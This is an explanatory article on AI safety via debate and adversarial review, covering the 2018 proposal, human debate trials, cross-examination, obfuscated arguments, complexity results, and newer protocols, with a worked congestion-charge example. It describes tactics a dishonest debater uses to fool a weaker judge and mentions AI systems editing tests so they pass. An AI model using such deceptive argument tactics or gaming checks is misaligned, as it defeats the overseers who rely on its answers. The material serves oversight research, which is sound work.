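# Debate and adversarial review of AI analyses by systems serving opposed parties

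## What adversarial review of an AI analysis is

In adversarial review of an AI analysis, one AI system produces an analysis, a second system with the opposite interest looks for flaws in it, and a judge reads the exchange and decides what to believe. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually call the exchange *debate*. The idea belongs to scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves.

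Long analyses were hard for readers to check before AI. When New York's transit authority planned to charge drivers for entering part of Manhattan, its environmental assessment came to nearly 5,000 pages with appendices, and the agency collected another 28,000 pages of public comments, according to the magazine Reason (2024). Few council members or shopkeepers will read that much. The rest trust the authors, distrust them, or wait for someone who dislikes the conclusion to read the document and report its worst flaws. In adversarial review, an AI system does that reading and reporting.

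### The 2018 proposal

The standard form of the idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), an OpenAI paper that proposes a game for training AI systems. In the usual training methods, people demonstrate a task for a system to imitate or, when they can't do the task themselves, rate the result. Few people could control a robot's joints through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Ratings stop working when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply. That reply might also be wrong, so the second system needs a chance to respond, and the exchange becomes a debate.

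*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) illustrates the remaining gap with an example from software engineering, where a slightly faulty training set-up is enough for AI systems to find cheats, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

In the simplest version of the game, two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so neither gains by going easy on its opponent. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered. Bob counters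 that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. A debate follows a single path through it, so neither side lists every consideration about beaches and weather. Each side chooses the branch that hurts the other most. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. An amateur who cannot judge any individual move by a professional can still count the final score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

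The same device deals with answers that are too long to read. Their example is a 100-page summary of how well quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by a central bank) has worked. The debaters would show the judge only the parts that matter to the dispute. This works only if those parts are genuine. Debaters can't usefully argue over a fact, such as how a coin landed, if nobody ever produces the evidence.

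The scheme depends on the paper's central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a system that faces a competent opponent does best by giving an answer that will survive attack, and training on many debates should push it toward true answers, even on questions the judge could not have settled alone. If the claim fails, the same training could make the system better at lying. Irving and colleagues did not claim to have settled this, and called it an empirical question for each setting. They offered an analogy with a theorem about computation and a small experiment on images of handwritten digits as tentative support.

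The 2018 paper also gives reasons for doubt. A judge who already believes a falsehood may hold on to it whatever the opponent argues. A capable system might win by exploiting such errors instead of by being right, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the current term for this, *judge hacking*. A debate that follows one line of argument may also mishandle a question that depends on many pieces of evidence. The 2018 paper proposes that one side state a summary and the other challenge any part of it, which works well when the parts simply add up but is less certain to work when they don't. The two sides also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

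### The roles, and the usual comparison

A *debater* is a system that argues for one side before a judge. The *judge* is whoever reads the exchange and decides, and is usually less able than the systems arguing. An *advocate* is a debater that serves a real party with a stake in the outcome, such as a trade association. In a one-sided debate, a *proposer* gives an answer and a *critic* assesses or attacks it without having to offer a rival answer.

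Debate systems differ in how free the critic is to agree with the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree if it found the answer correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, the two had opposing rewards. The judge model voted eight times on each answer. The proposer received the share of votes in its favour and the critic received the remainder, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One version of the critic's instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered, but under these rewards it still had nothing to gain from agreeing.

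Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with both people and a language model as experts. Their consultant had to defend the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. It could write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a system may learn to sound truthful without being so.

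Elasky and colleagues object that the arrangement makes consultancy look weaker than it is, because it forces the consultant to defend answers it would not endorse. In the *open consultancy* they prefer, the single system argues for whatever answer it has reached. That is also closer to what the reader of an AI analysis normally has, which is one system's best case for its own conclusion.

### What the word "debate" covers

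Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward over many debates, and after training the system can answer without a debate. Debate can also be used to review a finished answer, without training any model. A critic attacks a single analysis, and the reader judges that analysis. Elasky and colleagues recommend a procedure of this sort (answer, critique, verdict) as a form of oversight that needs few resources and no training.

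Success in training does not guarantee success in helping a reader judge a single analysis, or the reverse. Training can work even if the judge often errs, as long as the errors are random, because random errors average out. Systematic errors are a greater problem, because a system that plays thousands of rounds before the same judge has many chances to find the pattern. A reader judging a single analysis can't rely on errors averaging out, but the critic hasn't had thousands of rounds to practise on that reader.

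Where the sides come from also matters. In experiments, a researcher often assigns them. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the right and wrong answers to their debaters. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) has models play plaintiff and defendant before a model judge, with the plaintiff arguing yes and the defendant no, and neither serves a client. Assigning sides makes for clean experiments because the researcher knows the correct answer and can count how often the judge finds it. The 2018 design instead let both systems choose what to argue, and they could even give the same answer, so neither had to lie.

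Real parties also choose their sides, but mostly according to their interests. The governor's spokesperson counted 11 lawsuits over New York's congestion charge, ABC News reported in *Transit and environmental advocates sue NY governor over decision to halt Manhattan congestion toll*. A teachers' union, truckers and New Jersey residents sued before the charge was due to start, and transit advocates sued when the governor halted it. Opponents like these can both be wrong. They may share an interest in keeping something from the judge, and the richer one may bring the better system. Irving and colleagues could make the two sides equally strong by having one model play both, but nothing ensures that a residents' group and a retailers' association will have equally strong systems.

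In a separate line of research, "debate" means group discussion. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes how several models answer a problem, read one another's answers, revise their own, and finish with a consensus or a majority vote. There is no outside judge, and no model wins by showing that another is wrong. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a round of discussion leaves a model's belief in the correct answer unchanged on average, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from the vote. This theorem has little bearing on an exchange in which a critic tries to win and someone else decides.

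### A city congestion charge

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its centre. A residents' group that favours the charge has an AI system write an analysis. The analysis estimates the benefits at 40 million a year in local currency. Of this, 28 million is the value of travellers' saved time, based on one traffic study. It estimates the costs at 30 million a year, of which low-income drivers bear 12 million. It recommends the charge because the net benefit is 10 million a year. The city's retailers, who fear losing business, have their own AI system attack the analysis. The judge is a council member with no training in traffic engineering.

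Both systems are advocates here, the residents' system as proposer and the retailers' system as critic. The time savings are an obvious place for the critic to start, because reducing them by 10 million, a little over a third, would eliminate the net benefit. The critic might raise the following objections.

| Objection from the retailers' system | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|
| The traffic study does not contain the figure that the analysis takes from it. | Fact |
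| The study covers only a few months. | Fact |
| Drivers will come back once the roads are clear, so the savings will shrink. | Inference |
| Shops in the centre will lose customers, and the loss belongs among the costs. | Inference |
| An hour of a driver's time is worth less than the analysis assumes. | Inference, with a value choice inside it |
| A loss to low-income drivers should count for more than an equal loss to anyone else. | Value |

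Anyone could settle the disputes of fact by checking the study, but the council member may not have it at hand or may not know which page to read.

The inferences are harder to check, because a conclusion can be in doubt even when every document is accurate. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) found that New York's charge, which began in January 2025, raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. They measured the speeds from Google Maps trips, but inferred the 11% by comparing New York with a composite of other large American cities, which stands in for a New York without the charge. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which fits with some drivers returning as they learned that the roads were faster. A study of the early months alone would have overstated the charge's effect. Cook and colleagues also found no detectable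 effect on spending in shops and restaurants. The residents' system would surely cite that finding, and the retailers' system would reply that it may not apply to their city.

Competent analysts can reach very different answers to such questions. West and Börjesson (2015), in *The Gothenburg Congestion charges*, describe two analyses of London's congestion charge, both based on observed effects. One found a net benefit of about €70 million a year and the other a net loss of about the same size. Most of the gap arose because the pessimistic analysis left out time saved outside the charging zone and valued each hour at a lower rate. The Australian government's transport economists, in BITRE's *Moving urban Australia* (2008), likewise found that the London scheme's economic success depended heavily on the value assigned to time, and added that objective measures of that value disagree.

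The price of an hour is partly a measurement, since economists can study what people will give up to save time. West and Börjesson used an average of €10.80 an hour for commuting and €4.90 for other private trips. But richer people can generally pay more to save an hour, so somebody also has to choose whether a rich driver's hour should count for more than a poor driver's. That choice is a *value premise*, a statement of what matters and how much, which a recommendation depends on and facts alone cannot settle.

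The dispute over the 12 million also depends on a value premise. West and Börjesson found that Gothenburg's charge brought a net social benefit but took a larger share of income from people with low incomes. Whether to recommend the charge depends on how much the second finding matters. If each unit that low-income drivers lose in the imaginary city counts as *w* units and every other figure stays the same, the net benefit becomes 40 − 18 − 12*w*, which falls to zero when *w* is about 1.83. On these figures, a council member who gives such losses double weight should reject the charge and one who gives them equal weight should accept it, even if they agree about the traffic.

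Even this simple calculation depends on disputable facts. It assumes that none of the 40 million goes to low-income residents, which the residents' system would contest. If part of the 12 million is the charge itself, the city receives that money. BITRE treats such revenue as a transfer between members of the community, so whether it belongs among the costs depends on whether the analysis has already counted it as a benefit elsewhere.

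An analysis that adds up benefits and subtracts costs suits the 2018 game fairly well, since the opponent can pick one line of the total and the argument can then narrow to a page of a traffic study. But the council member could not look up the weight *w* anywhere. OpenAI left value-laden questions, where the judge's own biases can affect the decision, for later tests.

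## Trials with people as debaters, and the rules for cross-examination they produced

The 2018 paper left open whether a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested this with people playing the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* why people were a fair substitute. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to be careful, and a machine trained on the same signal would learn to be careless too. Rules that get honest answers out of the physicist might also work on the machine.

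Two debaters who knew physics well argued over a question in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.) The team wanted questions with one clearly right answer that the debaters could explain. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

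The team first planned to show debate transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read only one side's explanation or nothing at all. The workers rushed, but the debates still didn't work reliably with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team decided that the format was the problem. They set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes' reading, then repeatedly ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side had won, and wrote a rule against that tactic.

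### How dishonest debaters won, and the rules that followed

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the dishonest side could dodge questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The opponent stalled by asking what that meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and each side repeated its best point. So the team introduced a structure in which each side states two to four short claims, the other side objects to particular claims, and the next round deals with only one disputed objection.

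A debater could also mislead with true statements by breaking a problem down in the wrong way. An honest debater who only attacked the misleading framework tended to do badly, so the team had both sides build a case at the same time and then attack each other's. In 2020 they also began asking in every round which answer was better, given the claims made. This let a debater dispute what a set of true claims implied.

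Stalling was harder to stop. If a random draw decides which side picks the next claim to dispute, the dishonest side can pick the same pointless question whenever its turn comes, and the debate may never reach anything the judge understands. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy in which debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times, reach the flaw, and win the points back, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

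To discourage overconfidence, Barnes and Christiano switched to a score that measures how well the debaters' stated probabilities fit. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. If the score is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of nearly 0.09.

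The structured rounds made ambiguity a worse problem because claims had to be short. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater argued that a floating iceberg sits lower once the air inside it has escaped, so the iceberg's displacement rises and water must spill from the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does rise, but the water need not spill because the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, a rise in displacement would make the water spill, but no such rise occurs. The debater switched to whichever meaning helped defend the step being challenged. Honest debaters could explain the switch, but judges did not reliably follow the explanation, and a rule against ambiguity would have punished honest debaters too.

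### Cross-examination of a copy

The team's answer works only with software debaters, because it requires saving a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy, in up to 200 characters, what the statement meant, and the copy answers without having seen anything said since. The judge does not see this questioning. The opponent may repeat a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes.

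Barnes and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a question anyone can check, the number of primes up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine.

| Round | Dishonest claim | Honest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20. | There are 8. |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10. | There are 4. |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10. | There is 1. |

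In each round the dishonest debater supports its claim by splitting the range into two parts, and the next round examines the part that contains the extra prime. In the last round the word "between" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice, once in each part. If it excludes 5, the parts don't overlap, but the claim is false.

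The honest debater therefore asks a copy which meaning it intended before deciding what to attack. The copy doesn't know whether the honest debater will attack the claim itself or the way the parts fit together, so it can't choose the safer meaning. In the example, the copy excludes 5, so the honest debater disputes the count, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition. If a copy refuses to answer, its refusal is recorded. A copy that answers at random will contradict itself if asked often enough, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

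The judge can learn about the whole argument from that one small claim only because an opponent who wanted to win chose which parts to challenge. If an able opponent's best attack has failed, the parts it left alone are probably sound, but a weak critic's failure is little evidence of that. Barnes warned Filan that a transcript should not convince a judge by itself, because the judge has to assume that the unchallenged claims were right.

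People can't save copies of themselves, so the trials used substitute rules. Under one rule, a debater who got an unexpected answer in cross-examination could restart the debate from the point where the ambiguous term first appeared. This required good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep restarting indefinitely. Under another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered in the debater's place. The 2019 team had not yet tested its version of the teammate rule when it published, so its support for cross-examination came from theory and a few debates under the substitute rules.

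The method also assumes that the questioner knows what the copy will answer. Barnes and colleagues meet this condition by making both debaters copies of one model with access to each other's internal workings. A reader of their write-up objected that two copies with different tasks might still spend their effort on different things and so know different things. The assumption is even less likely to hold for advocates, which would probably run on different models and would have to let their opponents question their saved copies.

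Shifting positions is a problem with AI debaters too. In one of the training experiments in *Research update* (2026), the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last.

### The procedure applied to the 28 million

In the congestion example, the residents' system values travellers' saved time at 28 million a year. Suppose it supports the figure with three sub-claims:

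1. The charge affects 60 million trips a year.
2. It shortens each trip by four minutes on average.
3. An hour of travellers' time is worth 7 in local currency.

The arithmetic is right. Sixty million trips at four minutes each make 240 million minutes, or 4 million hours, and 4 million times 7 is 28 million. But suppose people make 60 million car trips a year in the whole city, only 36 million of those enter the charging zone, and the traffic study timed only trips into the zone.

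| Meaning of "trip" | Sub-claim 1: 60 million trips | Sub-claim 2: four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Any car trip in the city | True | No evidence |
| A trip into the charging zone | False, 36 million | True |

This is the iceberg problem again. The residents' system can answer an attack from the retailers' system on the number of trips by saying it meant the whole city, and an attack on the four minutes by saying it meant the zone.

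So the retailers' system first asks a copy of the residents' system, saved just after it wrote the three sub-claims, which trips it meant. If the answer is trips into the zone, the retailers' system disputes sub-claim 1, and the council member has to check only the annual count of cars entering the zone. If the answer is any trip in the city, the retailers' system disputes sub-claim 2, and the council member has to check which trips the study timed. Either check requires reading one page of the study and no knowledge of traffic engineering, provided the page is genuine. A program that matches quotations against their source can help establish that.

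Losing this point would not show that the charge is a bad idea. With 36 million trips, the time savings fall to 16.8 million, and the net benefit of 10 million becomes a loss of 1.2 million. But drivers elsewhere in the city may save time too, and an average of 26 seconds on each of the other 24 million trips would let the charge break even. The debate decides whether the analysis has supported its figure of 28 million, but the council member still needs to know which figure is best supported.

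A good critic would also consider which sub-claim could change the total most. Raux, Souche and Pons, in *Efficiency of Congestion Charging*, varied the inputs to a simulation of the London and Stockholm charges and concluded that accurate speeds mattered more than the value of an hour. That is a reason to attack the four minutes. But BITRE found that London's result depended heavily on the value of time, which is a reason to attack sub-claim 3. That sub-claim would split further. For example, guidance that the US Department of Transportation first issued in 1997 valued an hour at a percentage of hourly income that varied with the kind of trip. A critic could dispute the percentage, the income or the kind of trip.

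### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All these rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw in an argument is, but an honest debater doesn't always know. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes was confident that without friction it must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that the pressure should be higher in one pipe and its water should go further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

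Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate may be too hard for the debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language. An *obfuscated argument* reaches a false conclusion through a few wrong steps, and it is too long for anyone to find those steps by checking at random. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, though both may know that the conclusion is false.

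They show how to build one in formal logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. If A is false, the first is wrong. The debater can defend each claim in the same way. To support A, it picks another unsettled statement, B, and uses the statement "if B then A", which we can call C. It claims that C is true and that if C is true then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, and which one depends on B.

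Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds one claim in 1,024 is false. The opponent knows this but can't tell which one it is without settling A, B and the rest. If it guesses which half to follow at each split, it has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the error. A judge who checked 20 of the final claims at random would find the error about 2% of the time.

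The same recipe works in ordinary language. The debater argues for a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, then repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano thought they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them without checking every step.

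A judge faced with such an argument will naturally ask the opponent to show the error. An honest opponent who can't do so loses, and the false conclusion stands. But if the judge accepts the reply "there is an error somewhere, but I can't find it", a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are extremely hard to find. The honest debater offers a test that shows the number has prime factors, and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater can reply only that one of those two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the proof must be wrong. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof will be right, but so will almost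 every step in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge could consider how hard a mistake would be to find when deciding how much a failure to find one means. Failing to find a mistake in a short proof means more than failing to factor a huge number, because the first task is much easier. But they doubt that judges could usually tell the difference, because honest arguments written for a layperson can also be long and fragile. They partly wrote out two honest arguments about the physics questions. Each already ran to about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. An expert may have reached the same answer by a shortcut learned through long experience, which is hard to justify to anyone else.

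One reader of their report suggested that each side write out its full argument in advance so that the other could quote any contradictions. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was meant to handle much longer ones. Another suggestion was to debate whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's only reason for suspicion might be a feeling that the approach was messy.

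How much this threatens a cost-benefit analysis depends on how the argument is structured. If the analysis adds up many items, an error in one small item barely changes the total, so a serious error must be either in a large item, where a critic will look first, or in many small ones. Yet Barnes and colleagues describe how a debater can hide an overstatement by spreading it evenly over the parts. Suppose the time savings are summed over a thousand streets, the estimate for each street could be off by a fifth, and the residents' system raises every estimate by a tenth. No single estimate is provably wrong, so a debate that narrows to one street will miss the error. Measuring a random sample of the streets and averaging the differences could reveal it. A critic can't use this method on a long chain of modelling assumptions in which each depends on the one before.

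Theorists have since worked on formal remedies, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers described cross-examination as one way to deal with debaters who change their story depending on the line of questioning, and said that obfuscated arguments remained a problem.

### How much the trials can establish

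These trials were small, and the people who ran them often took part. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020) advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, who earned $30 an hour. The judges had five minutes for the final round. By the end, the team accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team published a list of failures and rule changes, but no rate of correct verdicts to compare with the 90% target.

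Trials with people are good at finding flaws in debate rules. If a person with some practice can beat a rule, a capable AI system probably can too, and one clear case is enough to show the flaw. This is why the findings about evasion and shifting meanings are convincing: anyone can read the iceberg argument and see how it works. But a rule that a handful of clever people can't beat may still fail against a system that has practised against it many thousands of times, and Barnes did not expect trials with people to provide strong assurance about powerful systems.

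The evidence on obfuscated arguments is weaker than the logic example may suggest. The team wrote several and found them hard to fault, but did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaw. Barnes said in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works, but was still pessimistic. A practised debater in physics might notice that an argument looks needlessly complicated. Barnes doubted that this would help in a field such as quantum physics, where the debater had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

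The trials also gave judges an advantage that a council member won't have. The team told them that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful, so a judge who caught one side in a lie could safely choose the other, and could accept anything both sides agreed on. A council member can't safely do either, because both advocates may be wrong.

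## What has been proved about debate between computing systems

The trials with people exposed rules that a dishonest debater could exploit, but no number of trials can show that a set of rules will work against every dishonest strategy. Theorists try to prove this instead. They replace the judge with a computer program, specify what each debater can compute, and work out which questions the judge will answer correctly.

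### Why a second debater helps a limited judge

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues let the judge be any program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters can compute anything.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a van can visit 50 shops by driving less than 200 kilometres. Alone, the judge might have to try an astronomical number of routes. If a single prover, Alice, shows the judge a short enough route, the judge only has to add up the distances. Problems in which every "yes" has a short proof of this kind make up the class NP. Alice has no comparable way to prove that a route is the shortest possible, but this becomes easy to settle if she names a route and an opponent, Bob, wins by naming a shorter one. If Bob can compute anything and still can't name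 a shorter route, Alice's is the shortest.

Each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. In the table, q is the question and H is the judge's program, which outputs 1 when Alice wins.

| Who speaks | Alice can win if | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice, once | there is an x with H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
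| Alice and Bob in turn, for a polynomial number of turns | there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ … with H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go that limits the number of turns. Complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

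Debates of this length can settle any PSPACE problem, because a textbook theorem turns each one into a statement like the one in the last row, with alternating choices and a quick test at the end. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. Debates of this length can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins under perfect play by going through the possible debates one at a time and reusing the same memory.

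Debate can save the judge work in checking a long computation. Suppose Alice claims that a traffic simulation with no random element ends in gridlock after a million steps. Alice states where every car is at step 500,000, and Bob says which half of the run contains an error. Alice then states where every car is at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

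A single prover can also prove claims beyond NP if the judge may keep asking it questions chosen at random. Shamir proved in 1992 that such a judge can decide everything in PSPACE without a second debater. However, his proof needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for a person's judgement. Theorists instead treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result fails for computations that consult an oracle, while the debate result still holds. This difference is the main theoretical reason for adding an opponent.

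Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power leaves out how much computation they need to play well. To know which half of the traffic simulation is wrong, Bob has to run it. A million steps is easy, but PSPACE also includes simulations whose number of steps doubles with every character added to the question, and no real system could run those for long questions. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results only analogies. The assumption matters most when false claims are easy to make and hard to refute, as with obfuscated arguments, because a real Bob might never find a flaw that an unlimited one would find at once.

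### Doubly efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for the honest side. It requires the honest debater to win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than the honest debater. Debaters and judge can all consult the human-judgement oracle, but only the judge's questions take up human time, because the judge asks real people while the debaters predict what people would say.

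In the simplest version, Alice writes out all T steps of an argument, Bob names a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T, while the number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows. An obfuscated argument can't defeat Bob, because he can check the steps one by one. But Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.

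People often disagree, so a question put to them may have no fixed answer. In another version of the protocol, Alice therefore states the probability of a "yes" at each step, given the answers so far. Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge her stated probability.

Suppose the residents' system, as Alice, claims that a careful reader would probably accept the traffic study behind its congestion analysis. A reader accepts the study only after answering yes to three questions:

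1. Are the streets in the study typical of the charging zone?
2. Did the study last long enough?
3. Do its measurements support a saving of four minutes a trip?

| Step | True probability of "yes" | Probability Alice states | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Bob lets it pass, and the random draw gives "yes" |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Bob stops the debate |
| 3 | 0.9 | – | The debate never gets here |

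The true chance of three yeses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 32%. By overstating the second step, Alice would raise the estimate to 73%.

At step 1, Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.37 and 0.81. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part, which leaves 0.18. Because 0.18 is below 0.9, Alice's estimate of the share of people who would say yes, the answer to step 1 counts as "yes". The result is random if even one of them chose at random, so neither can fix it alone. At step 2, Bob expects only 40% of people to say yes and stops the debate. The judge puts that one question to a sample of people. If 41 out of 100 say yes, Bob wins. Had Bob stopped at step 1, the sample would have confirmed Alice's estimate and she would have won, so Bob gains nothing by stopping the debate when her estimate is right.

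Small overstatements are harder to catch. Suppose a conclusion requires a yes at each of 100 steps, and the true probability of yes at each step is 0.99. The probability of the conclusion is then about 37%. If Alice states 1 for every step, each statement is off by only 0.01, but the conclusion appears certain. The theorem therefore requires a number K such that, if no step's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. For this chain, K is at least 63.

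Under that condition, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. A claim is "true" here if the final answer is yes with a probability above two thirds, and "false" if that probability is below one third. The number of questions to people grows with K², not with the length of the argument. The judge therefore saves work only when K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps, and in the chain of 100, K is far too large.

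The constants are also very large. In the three-step example, K = 3 is enough, but the published protocol would require the judge to accept only errors below 1/1,800 and to collect about 179 million answers to measure an error that precisely. The theorem shows how the judge's work grows, but the protocol is impractical with these constants.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example close to a real review, in which one system, Alice, surveys the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other system, Bob, objects, people examine only that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. In a further version, Alice also has to propose and justify the plan for the survey. After training, the two systems would still debate, but without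 people, and a user would trust Alice's output unless Bob stopped the debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debate was meant for arguments too long to write out, and for those Bob may not know where the error is. In the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob doesn't have to know. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. They proceed as follows:

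1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. Alice also splits the claim into q sub-claims, whose answers settle the claim by an agreed rule.
3. Bob states a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. Alice gains if these new probabilities show that Bob's earlier one was off in the direction Alice named, and loses if it was off in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the reverse.
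5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat the process on it. After d rounds, a person judges what is left.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false, that one of the ten sub-claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent. If Alice picks a sub-claim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to find the false sub-claim to win.

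The same reply also works against some honest arguments. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, Alice knows it, and a dishonest Bob gives the same answers as before. Bob is completely wrong about the main claim but is only 0.1 off on each sub-claim, so Alice can win very little by pursuing any of them. Bob can repeat this at every level.

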